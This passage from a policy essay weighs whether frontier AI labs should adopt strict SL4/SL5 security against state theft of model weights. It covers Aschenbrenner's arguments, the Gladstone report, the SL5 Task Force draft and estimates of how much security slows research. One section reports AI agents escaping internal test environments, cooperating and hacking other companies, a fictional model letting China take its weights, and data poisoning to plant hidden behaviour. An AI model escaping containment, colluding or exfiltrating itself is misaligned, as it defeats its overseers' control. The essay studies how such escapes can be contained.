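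A lab might also limit how long it has to work under such restrictions. AI Lab Watch suggests preparing for SL5 in advance so that a lab can switch to it quickly when its models become dangerous enough. By its estimate, compressing the work into less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, so a lab that waits until the last moment may be unable to afford it. AI could do some of the security work by the time SL5 is needed, which is a reason to start with the parts it can't speed up.

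Some sceptics would put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft, although they doubt that labs will do this either, because labs would have to admit that their defences will probably fail. But the sceptics' argument is mainly against SL5, so a government that accepted it could still require SL4, which would force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations, instead of a routine one, to steal the weights.

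## The case that a lead which can be stolen is no lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential reply to the speed argument in June 2024, in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He accepts that strict security would slow American labs but argues that the country would lose more without it. Suppose security slows every lab by 10 percent. A lab that slowed down alone might fall behind its competitors, but if they all did, the country would still have 90 percent of its normal algorithmic progress as an advantage over China. It would have no such advantage if the labs stayed open and China stole every advance immediately.

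Aschenbrenner also expects the government to demand strict security eventually, probably in a rush just before someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A lab that had tightened its security year by year would lose less time then than one starting from nothing.

He also wants to protect the lead for the sake of safety. A country one to two years ahead could spend an extra six months making sure that its most powerful systems behave as intended. A companion chapter of *Situational Awareness* calls this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. A country only one to two months ahead would not have that time.

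He most fears the theft of a model that can automate AI research, just before that automation takes off. China could use copies of it for its own research and catch up even from far behind. He thought stolen weights mattered much less in 2024, because GPT-4 would not have helped China much without the methods behind it, but he considered protecting algorithmic secrets already urgent. He estimated that stealing those secrets would be worth at least as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger, while American chip controls perhaps tripled China's computing costs.

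Aschenbrenner disputes the view that American labs could lose their secrets or weights and still stay ahead by moving faster in other ways. He argues that China may be able to build power plants and data centres faster and may take fewer precautions, so models as good as America's might be all it needs to win. Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same files.

### What the comparison assumes

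Aschenbrenner's 10 percent figure is an illustration, and his comparison treats speed and lead as the same thing. Suppose American labs make 12 months' worth of progress in a year, while Chinese labs make 8 without stealing anything. The American lead grows by 4 months. If security slows the American labs by 10 percent, they make 10.8 months' worth of progress and their lead grows by only 2.8, which reduces the year's gain by nearly a third. If the Chinese labs make 11 months' worth, the same slowdown turns a gain of 1 month into a small loss. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show that his comparison is strongest if Chinese labs are much slower without theft. Aschenbrenner believed they were, and expected American labs to be years ahead by default.

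A lead of zero is also hard to reconcile with what has happened since. No public estimate has put a lab fully at SL4, yet Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the United States was six to nine months ahead. Sacks's figure is a judgement, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might have very good models it hasn't shown. But if China had stolen everything at once and been able to use it, there would be no lead to estimate. Supporters of strict security can reply that the lead would have been longer if the labs had been better protected, or that a patient thief would wait for a more valuable model, as China does in *AI 2027*. Once losing the lead is treated as a probability rather than a certainty, the case for security depends on a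 break-even calculation about how likely a theft is and how much of the lead it would take.

China would have to keep stealing to leave the United States with no advantage from month to month. Continuous theft would mostly involve algorithmic secrets, and the 90 percent in Aschenbrenner's comparison is algorithmic progress. A mandate that covered only weights would still allow much of the leakage he describes.

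He thinks labs can protect their secrets too. Perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and the lab can vet and monitor them closely. Trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But neither kind of protection would stop distillation. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply Chinese models' training data.

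Aschenbrenner's historical example also concerns secrets. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists made a faulty measurement, had no published result to check it against and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb project. If he is right, keeping one result secret was extremely valuable. But Fermi only had to hold back a paper, so the example is little help in estimating how much working on isolated networks would slow a lab.

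Finally, the comparison assumes that the security works. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably steal the weights if that were its top priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would take something close to a government project. A mandate that left labs to do the work alone could therefore slow them down without preventing theft.

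### What 10 percent would buy

Aschenbrenner lists what he thinks would be necessary against an all-out Chinese effort:

- Data centres with no outside connections, for running models as well as training them, and guarded like the most secure military bases.
- Secure rooms, of the kind that governments use for classified intelligence, for all research staff.
- Intense vetting, constant monitoring, strict separation between teams and less freedom to leave the job.
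- Approval from several people before any code runs.
- Strict limits on outside software, and continual test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body.

This list resembles RAND's SL5 and goes beyond it in places. Researchers run code all day, so the approval rule alone could delay almost everything they do. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that the whole list would slow research by only 10 percent, and the slowdown could be far larger.

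He also describes milder measures, such as copying the practices of secretive hedge funds. These might slow research by 10 percent or less, but he expects them to stop only ordinary economic espionage. The comparison looks so favourable partly because it weighs a slowdown that might fit the milder measures against the benefit of the extreme ones.

His case for starting early is stronger, at least for things that take a long time to build, and AI Lab Watch also advised labs to prepare ahead of time. But starting early saves time only if the government eventually demands strict security. If it never does, labs that wait will have avoided the burden. Some measures may also become less burdensome with time, as vetting staff does in *AI 2027* once AI does much of the research. That would be a reason to start on buildings and hardware now and leave some staff rules until later.

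The argument that a lead gives time for safety work can support either side. If the United States leads by six to nine months, a six-month pause for safety would use up most or all of that lead, so losing much of it to either theft or slower research would leave too little time for the pause. A lead also doesn't guarantee safety work, because a lab that is far ahead can keep going without pausing.

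### What the Gladstone report adds

Harris and Harris (2025) argue more bluntly in *America's Superintelligence Project* that until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the company Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how the United States could build and protect a national superintelligence project. They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and data centre builders.

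Harris and Harris add that American intelligence agencies aren't free to spy on American companies, but China's are. China may therefore know more about a lab's newest work than the US government does, and a breakthrough in California could strengthen the Chinese military before it strengthens the American one. On this view, faster research at an unprotected lab may make the United States worse off relative to China. Harris and Harris want the country to secure its labs before pushing towards superintelligence.

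They also warn of sabotage. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former NSA officers, thought the most likely outcome on the current path was that a rival would wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence, steal the model, damage the lab's infrastructure and finish the work itself. One former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Sabotage can also lead to theft, because a lab that loses its secure site may have to move its work to a less secure one. RAND's benchmarks concern theft of weights, so a lab could meet them and still be vulnerable to sabotage.

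Many of the report's conclusions go further than the interviews behind them.

| Subject | What people told Harris and Harris | What Harris and Harris concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | A former defence official thought China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading labs severely | The United States should assume that China knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to its own companies |
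| Weights | A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy valuable weights, and that went unfixed for months | A theft would instantly cut any lead in basic model training to zero or less |
| Time | A security expert estimated that SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years; teams studying existing data centres provisionally concluded that nobody could upgrade them far enough | A national project needs a new data centre with security built in from the start |

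Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and the published report has many redactions, so outsiders can't check much of this. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. The public cases the pair cite in support include phishing emails to OpenAI employees, a Google engineer who took trade secrets, and the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft. These are good evidence that spies target the industry, but none is a theft of a frontier model's weights. Even if China has a spy in every lab, those spies may not be able to obtain everything.

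Harris and Harris also qualify the claim that there is no lead. They note that a country with more computing power could get better results from the same model, and so might keep some of its advantage after a theft. They call Chinese labs genuine contenders even without espionage, so perfect security wouldn't preserve the whole lead. And they accept their opponents' central worry, writing that falling behind because of needlessly burdensome security would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft.

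In one interview, a former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company understood the danger but expected no serious punishment for weak security and thought it would lose the race if tighter security slowed it down. The researcher admitted having no direct knowledge of what the company's leaders thought. If the guess is right, warning labs about spies won't change much, but a mandate with penalties might.

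In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris described the problem as overconstrained because people may be unable to control superintelligence and the United States can't currently verify any deal with China to hold back. The host, Nathan Labenz, accepted much of what the interview reported about the labs' poor security. But he saw the number of holes to fix, and the powers a government would need to fix them, as reasons to try to rebuild trust with China rather than start a national project to secure the labs for a race.

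### Stronger statements in 2026

Former officials gave similar warnings in public in 2026. In July, some told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony strengthens the evidence of a threat, but it also raises a problem for Aschenbrenner and for Harris and Harris, who rely on those agencies to help protect the labs.

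In December Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic had not fully reached even SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She explicitly supported a requirement but didn't specify a security level, so her remark isn't a call for SL4 or SL5. Mehta (2026) relayed both comments in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* and noted that the necessary measures could slow development. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its defences were not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques.

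*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, also places the leading labs at roughly SL3. It describes an incident in April in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model without permission is much less serious than taking its weights, but the incident shows how outsiders can get in through a supplier.

Harjas (2026) makes the most demanding version of this argument in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, saying that the United States should not let its labs push the frontier at all until they are secure against states. Harjas cites as evidence that security start-ups have broken into leading labs within hours. In July one of them took over two OpenAI employees' accounts. That is still far from stealing the weights, though it may expose code and other algorithmic secrets.

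Aschenbrenner would accept a slowdown, while Harjas would make further progress conditional on security. But if SL4 takes 1.5 to 2 years, as the Gladstone report's expert estimated in 2025, and Chinese labs keep up their pace, a lead of six to nine months would disappear before the work was finished. Harjas's proposal makes more sense if Chinese labs depend heavily on American models and would slow down too, or if American labs can do much of the security work before they have to stop.

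### Keeping a lab's own models in

Isolation would be useful even if China had no AI industry, because a lab may also need to stop its own models from getting out. Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defence against AI that pursues its own goals, and says labs should build and test superintelligence on an isolated cluster. Harris and Harris argue that good containment could stop a model from copying its weights to the outside, and that catching it trying would be a valuable warning. They don't expect containment to hold a true superintelligence for long.

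Spies can make containment harder. Harris and Harris quote a former Israeli intelligence operative who feared that a rival might tamper with training data and plant hidden behaviour in an American model. The rival could then influence the model without stealing it. A model can also help the spies. In the AI Futures Project's second story, Agent-4 deliberately lets China take its weights.

The danger became less hypothetical in 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's agents had been cooperating with one another before the attack on Hugging Face. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) links such breakouts to the case for independent oversight of frontier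 AI.

The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its models for safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that public release was no longer the important barrier, since a capable model with bad goals could do harm during training or internal tests. A security rule that applied only from release would come too late. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter test environments and monitoring would all help. But he said it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

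Strict security also helps a lab contain its own models, which weakens the argument that it only sacrifices speed. A lab that isolates its test systems gets some of this protection even if no spy ever attacks, and OpenAI accepted long delays in August largely for that reason. But containment doesn't justify every measure at SL4 and SL5. It is a much stronger reason for isolated networks, limits on outgoing data and approval for risky runs than for bodyguards for executives or searches for hidden microphones. It also requires some protections that a rule about weights could miss, because a model can attack other companies from a poorly sealed test environment even if its weights never move.

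## The case for lowering the cost before requiring anything

Aschenbrenner and his opponents both treat slower research as an unavoidable result of strict security. Some of the people trying to build that security think the size of the slowdown depends on how labs design it and how long they have to prepare. A lab that had to isolate its data centres next month would lose a lot of research time, while one that had spent three years planning its buildings, chips and software around an isolated network might lose much less. On this view, labs and governments should reduce the slowdown first and decide later whether to require strict security.

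The most detailed attempt comes from the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart helps to lead. It began in March 2025 and a year later had about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from leading labs, government security specialists and data centre operators. The group wants American labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the group, gives three to six months for switching it on.

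### The draft standard

The Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026, is a preliminary draft (version 0.1). It is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The overlay repeats the catalogue's wording for a control and adds whatever a lab must do differently to reach SL5. For example, the catalogue calls for entrances with two sets of interlocking doors at places the organisation chooses, and the overlay requires them at every way in and out of the secure area. The Task Force chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so they can easily see what they would have to add.

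The draft contains 43 controls from 10 of the catalogue's families. Most cover communications (11), supply chains (9), the purchase of systems and services (5) and the integrity of software and hardware (5). Another 4 cover access, 3 cover buildings and 3 cover staff, and the remaining 3 families have one control each.

These are only part of what SL5 would need. The Task Force started with whatever takes years to prepare, because labs can't add it quickly. Chips are the clearest example. The draft calls for AI processors that decrypt weights only inside the chip and can block access by the computer they are plugged into. Manufacturers must build in these features before finalising a chip's design. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, this isolation still depends on the host computer's main processor, and the gap in physical protection that RAND noted in 2024 remains. Buildings would have to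 follow US rules for rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff vetting also takes time to set up.

The Task Force says it wants to protect the labs without slowing their innovation, and it invites evidence that might change its requirements. But the draft contains no estimate of what any control would cost or how much it would slow research.

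### How the design tries to spare researchers

Under the draft, a lab would isolate its whole research network from the internet and keep its most sensitive weights in smaller, stricter zones called weight enclaves. Inside an enclave, only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed can run. Researchers cannot code interactively there, which means typing a few lines and seeing the result at once. On the rest of the isolated network, researchers and AI models can run code that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as it runs in a confined environment with limited privileges. This is much looser than Aschenbrenner's list, which requires several people to approve all code before it runs. The Task Force asks for two-person approval mainly for actions involving the protected weights or their encryption keys.

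How much time this saves depends on the kind of research. Someone testing a new training method on a small, low-risk model could work outside the enclaves, much as they do today. A researcher examining the weights of the lab's best model to understand how it works would have to work inside an enclave and wait for every new piece of code to pass testing. Training and fine-tuning that model would also have to happen inside an enclave.

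Another control limits how much data can leave an enclave, using hardware that a thief can't override with software. RAND's benchmarks include similar output caps, but the Task Force hasn't set a number because the right limit depends on the size of the model. It focuses more on helping labs work within the limit. A lab could remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers across the boundary, or send only summaries of results. It could also have the protected model write a high-level plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out.

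A rough calculation shows why a lab would need such methods. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave the enclave, which is about 12 billion tokens of plain text at four bytes each. If 1,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens a second and all of that text left the enclave, they would use up the month's allowance in about three days. The number of copies and their speed are illustrative, but a lab that automated its research would probably run many more than 1,000.

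Training across several sites is harder to preserve. Each enclave must sit in a single facility and can't have a direct network connection to another enclave, so large transfers must go on encrypted drives. The Task Force accepts that this may make it infeasible to train one model at several sites, though it speculates that labs could do reinforcement learning at separate sites and exchange updates on physical drives once a day. OpenBrain faces the same difficulty in *AI 2027* and keeps its fast links. With years of notice, a lab could put its computing power in one place, but this would be hard for a lab that had already spread it across the country.

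The staff rules are also meant to save time. Thiergart argued in 2025 that US security clearances were too slow for AI companies, which employ many non-US citizens, and that the usual government practice of dividing information among small groups would reduce productivity too much. The draft proposes a private system with five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the government's background questionnaire, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. People at the top two levels and their referees also go through interviews. New staff can start work under extra safeguards before vetting is finished. But the Task Force acknowledges that private vetting has limits and that labs may need government help to keep out a determined state's spies.

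The building rules could undo much of this gain. People can use the isolated network only from inside a secure area, where wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned. Only people at the highest sensitivity level, which is meant for the custodians of the weights, may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, the rule means an ordinary researcher would need a constant escort even to use the part of the network set aside for free experimentation. A lab would have to put most of its researchers through the strictest vetting or employ many escorts. The draft does allow secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted links, so labs would not have to get engineers to move to a data centre in the desert, which Thiergart thought would be extremely hard.

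Researchers would also wait longer for outside material. All external data, including code and training sets, would go to a separate holding area for automated screening, and people would review some or all of what the screening flagged. The Task Force says existing methods can't reliably catch content planted by a sophisticated attacker, so protection would be incomplete even with the delay.

Better engineering helps less with algorithmic secrets, which are small enough to get past a limit on outgoing data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more over secrets than over weights, because protecting what people know means restricting more of their daily work. They think the first two levels of protection for secrets impose little burden, but the top two would probably change how a company operates.

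### A sprint at public expense

Private companies can't do all of this preparation themselves, and some of it would benefit every lab. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, therefore proposed a two- to three-year national programme. The White House's National Security Council and science office would coordinate the Pentagon, the Commerce and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others.

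Much of the research would aim to make existing systems safer without rebuilding them. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop tools that rewrite insecure software while keeping its functions. It would also develop methods that companies without specialist staff could use to prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund or join research on secure AI hardware and bring the hardware at least part of the way to market. The government would also release some of its own anti-tampering technology, which it has sometimes withheld from industry as sensitive. If this worked, labs might not have to replace as much of their familiar software as RAND feared.

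The data centres are the most expensive part. After a feasibility study, the Pentagon or the Energy Department would fund or build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. The government would then own full-scale SL5 sites and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with some national laboratories. Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't explain the estimate or give a budget for the research or the pilots.

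Nevo argues that creating the option of SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, since nobody has to use the tools straight away. This is largely true of research on secure chips or building a new site, which draw more on money than on researchers' time. The slowdown would begin when a lab moved its work into the secure system. The sprint could reduce that slowdown, but Nevo doesn't estimate by how much. The proposal also leaves open whether the government would eventually require labs to use the tools, reward them for doing so, or let them choose.

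That choice matters because Nevo blames weak security on the collective-action problem and on companies suffering only part of the harm from a theft. Less burdensome security would weaken both problems without removing them. If switching on SL5 still slowed a lab by 10 percent, the lab would have the same reason as now to wait for its competitors.

### How other industries handled the cost

Other American industries have faced similar problems. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health care, electricity, payment cards and government contractors. In most of these industries, regulators or industry groups had concluded that companies would spend too little on security on their own. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and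 cybersecurity, although few of them worked at AI labs at the time.

The rewards are mostly permission to do business. A cloud company that meets the federal standard can sell to government agencies, and it can lose that right if its security later falls short. Nuclear plants can't operate without a licence. Punishments include fines and, for deliberate mishandling of classified information, prison. Regulators also use publicity. The US health department lists breaches affecting more than 500 people on a public website, often called the "wall of shame". Regulators rarely start with the harshest penalties, and usually give a company time to fix the problem first.

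Regulators have limited the burden of security rules in several ways. Before imposing rules on chemical facilities, the Department of Homeland Security estimated what compliance would cost. It applied the rules only to sites with enough dangerous chemicals, and it set 18 goals but let sites choose how to meet them. A university laboratory, for example, could lock down one building without fencing off the campus. The federal programme for cloud companies has three tiers, with stricter rules where a breach would do more harm. The government also offers small defence contractors free advice and training, though many small firms still find the rules a serious barrier to defence work.

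These methods might work for AI labs, but strict security would change how researchers do their work, while a chemical plant that builds a better fence can go on making chemicals much as before. Mitch and colleagues had too little data to tell which regimes produced the best security, and they don't report how much any of them slowed research.

For AI, they set out four options and rated each one. The ratings are their judgements.

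| Option | Labs covered | Security | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law enforced by a government institute | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| A security test for selling AI to federal agencies | Those that want the business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Those that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Those that take part | Low | Low |

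They don't recommend one option for every situation. If officials think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, a law may be justified, and if they think the risks are more modest, a lighter approach may be enough. Their example of a law would apply the strictest rules to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A regulator could suspend training at a lab that repeatedly broke the rules, and fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million. Yet the law's goals roughly match SL3 and SL4, and SL5 appears only in the option for government suppliers, for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data.

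Mitch and colleagues think a government could help labs with some of the hardest work, whichever option it chose. The National Security Agency could test the labs' defences using the methods of foreign spies, and existing government programmes that screen workers in sensitive jobs could help vet lab staff. This would reduce the cost to the labs, but the restrictions on daily research would remain.

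Mitch and colleagues also want NIST to develop technical standards with the industry. They compared RAND's measures for SL2 to SL4 with existing standards and found several that no standard covered in detail, including limits on a model's output and monitoring of who uses the weights. NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, based on the same catalogue that the Task Force used. But NIST (2026), an outline for overlays on predictive AI, proposes starting from the catalogue's moderate level of protection, whereas the Task Force plans to build on the requirements for classified defence systems. A legislator who wanted to require SL5 today could cite only a partial, unofficial draft.

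### Whether labs would use it

Voluntary standards have a poor record in the industries that Mitch and colleagues studied. The electricity industry had voluntary reliability rules for decades, but some companies didn't fully follow them, and Congress made such rules enforceable after the 2003 blackout. Health care companies at first mostly assessed their own compliance, and officials who later audited them found that many lacked basic protections. Defence contractors vouched for their own security until auditors found in 2019 that some didn't even use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. If companies skipped a measure that cheap, labs may well skip an SL5 standard that disrupts their research.

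Supporters of preparation can answer that voluntary standards also helped in the electricity industry. The industry had written and tested its standards before the government made them compulsory, so regulators didn't have to start from nothing. The Task Force could do the same for AI. Its draft credits OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief as contributors, though they may not endorse all of it. A mandate imposed before such work was finished might also lock in the wrong measures. Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities, and some facilities found it no longer relevant.

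A harder objection to answer is that nobody has measured how much the design would slow research. Without a figure, a lab can't tell whether the Task Force has reduced the slowdown from 40 percent to 10 or barely changed it. Nevo's pilot sites would provide some evidence, but little about the effect on research, because they wouldn't train models. A better test, which neither Nevo nor the Task Force proposes, would put one research team on an isolated network with a weight enclave for several months and compare its output with that of a similar team elsewhere.

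The most serious objection is that less disruptive security may arrive too late. The Task Force designed its standard mainly for a lab close to fully automating AI research. Its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously. If either is right, a system ready in 2028 or 2029 could miss the period when labs need it most. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably come after automated research. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late but could still succeed.

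An immediate mandate wouldn't by itself produce chips that don't exist yet, but a legal deadline would give labs a reason to order them and manufacturers a reason to design them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any organisation that may eventually need the top security levels to start planning its buildings, vetting and supply chains now. A government could make that advice compulsory first, requiring labs to prepare secure sites, order suitable hardware and set up vetting, perhaps with public money. The rules that slow daily research, such as the ban on interactive coding near the weights, would apply only when the government decided that the models had become dangerous enough.

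A phased mandate would also settle who decides when to switch on SL5, since every American lab would have to do so together. Its weakness is that this would take six months. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 only a month after OpenBrain finishes it. For SL5 to be in place in time, the government would have to act on a forecast of the next model's capabilities, and labs would start losing research time before anyone knew whether the forecast was right.

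## How strict security slows research, and by how much

The time researchers would lose to strict security depends on which parts of their work the rules delay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how AI agents are changing the company's research, uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing an experiment, building the code and data, running the experiment, analysing the results and sharing the findings. Most ideas fail or need repair, so a project goes through these phases many times. A rule that adds one working day to each round adds four weeks to a project with 20 rounds.

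### Which steps each measure delays

Software approval mainly delays the building phase. Researchers at a frontier lab use a huge number of outside programs, some maintained by volunteers. Under strict security, the lab has to vet each program or write a replacement. A replacement takes engineers' time and may be less secure at first, because far fewer people have used it and found its flaws. Much of this work happens once, when the lab moves to approved tools, but some continues because researchers keep wanting new ones.

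Reviewing the lab's own code causes recurring delays. Suppose an experiment takes ten working days and needs five small corrections to code that accesses the weights. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, each correction must wait at least 24 hours, so the experiment takes at least 15 days unless the researcher can submit several corrections together.

An isolated network affects both building and running experiments. A researcher working inside it can't search the web for an error message, download a dataset or install a new library. Everything brought in has to be screened, which under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers whatever a model might read, including prompts, settings files, images and video. The lab chooses how strict the filter is, and a stricter filter stops more poisoned data but also delays more harmless files.

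Limits on outgoing data are hardest on interpretability researchers, who study a model's inner workings. They record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 numbers of two bytes each at every layer. Recording them all takes 2 megabytes per token, so RAND's SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month would cover 25,000 tokens, or about 19,000 words of text. For a model of this size, researchers would have to do the analysis where the weights are stored, with approved tools. Reviewers might also refuse to release the recordings, which could reveal something about the weights. The limit would hardly affect researchers who need only a model's test scores.

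Operations on the weights, such as copying them, take longer when a second person must approve them. The draft SL5 standard requires at least one of the two people to be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. Giving approval may take a minute, but finding a custodian at night or on a weekend could take hours. A lab can shorten the wait by appointing more custodians, but each one is another person a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit.

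When a lab divides its staff into separate groups, researchers have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. Two groups may run the same failed experiment. The slowdown is hard to measure because nobody records the suggestions colleagues would have made. Some people may also enjoy the job less and leave.

Secure offices slow research mostly by delaying experiments. If researchers can reach the network only from a guarded room, they can't check a training run from home. A run that fails at 11 p.m. may leave thousands of chips idle until morning unless the lab has someone on site to watch it.

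Clearances affect every phase because they determine who can do the work. New staff have to wait, some foreign staff never qualify, and others may refuse the conditions. Under the draft standard, people in sensitive posts must report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and those in the most sensitive posts must also accept restrictions after they leave. The lab repeats its checks every 13 to 18 months. If every American lab had the same rules, researchers who disliked them couldn't avoid them by moving to another one, but could still move abroad or leave the field.

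### A simple model of the slowdown

The size of the slowdown depends on how much of the work security affects and how long it delays that work. Suppose a share f of the work takes k times as long, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take 1 unit of time now takes

(1 − f) + fk

units. If 20 percent of the work takes 1.5 times as long, the total is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the lab runs about 9 percent slower. If 40 percent takes twice as long, the total is 1.4, and the lab runs about 29 percent slower. The table gives the slowdown for other combinations.

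| Share of work affected | 1.5 times as long | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5% | 9% | 17% | 47% |
| 20 percent | 9% | 17% | 29% | 64% |
| 40 percent | 17% | 29% | 44% | 78% |

These inputs are illustrative. Under the earlier formula for how long a lead lasts, a lab with a 6-month lead over an otherwise equally fast rival would stay ahead for about 66 months if security slowed it by 9 percent, and for 21 months if security slowed it by 29 percent. So the argument about China depends largely on whether security slows a small part of the work mildly or a large part severely.

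As the last column shows, if waits make a tenth of the work take ten times as long, research runs at little more than half its former speed. A lab that wants to reduce the slowdown should therefore look for the steps with the longest queues. Aschenbrenner's illustrative 10 percent slowdown would fit rules that doubled the time needed for about a tenth of the work.

The model may overstate the loss because it counts all waiting time as wasted, when researchers can work on something else while they wait. But it can also understate the loss, because some experiments become impossible rather than slow, and researchers who get fewer attempts may stop trying risky ideas. It also leaves out people who lose access altogether.

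### Why computing power softens the loss

AI models improve because labs find better methods and train on more chips. Office rules and code reviews slow the search for methods but not the delivery of chips. If half of a lab's progress came from added computing power and security slowed only the other half, by 29 percent, overall progress would slow by about 14 percent.

Research into methods also depends on chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. AI Lab Watch estimates that making every employee ten times faster would make overall progress only about three times faster, which implies that the pace of progress rises roughly with the 0.48 power of staff speed. If the same relationship holds when staff slow down, a 29 percent loss of staff speed would slow progress by about 15 percent, and a 9 percent loss by about 4 percent. These figures extrapolate far from a rough estimate that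 was not based on labs under tight security. The estimate already includes the effect of computing power on overall progress, so halving these results to account for it would count that effect twice.

This protection disappears if security delays the computing power itself. A rule that new chips may run only in SL5 buildings would delay their use until those buildings were finished, and the ban on fast links between weight enclaves could prevent a lab from combining the chips it already has. Security also uses computing power. At OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20 percent, a lab that used half its computing power to run monitored models would need another 10 percent of the total to monitor them. A lab with a fixed number of chips would then do about 9 percent less research.

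### What labs have disclosed

In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls adopted under ASL-3. They include a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights, a list of approved programs for staff computers, and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. To set the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic did not mention any effect on research speed in the announcement. The system could then block suspicious traffic when bandwidth use was unusual, and Anthropic planned to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to remove the weights before anyone noticed. Those tighter limits would be more likely to interfere with researchers' work.

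Around the same time, OpenAI restricted access to sensitive information and vetted staff more thoroughly, according to a Financial Times report relayed by SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, based on the same reporting, adds that OpenAI kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet and blocked outside connections without explicit approval.

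Some OpenAI employees found the early restrictions almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI later refined the rules. These accounts are anonymous and include no numbers, but they suggest that crude rules cause some of the slowdown, which shrinks as a lab adjusts them. A mandate with a short deadline would leave less time for that adjustment.

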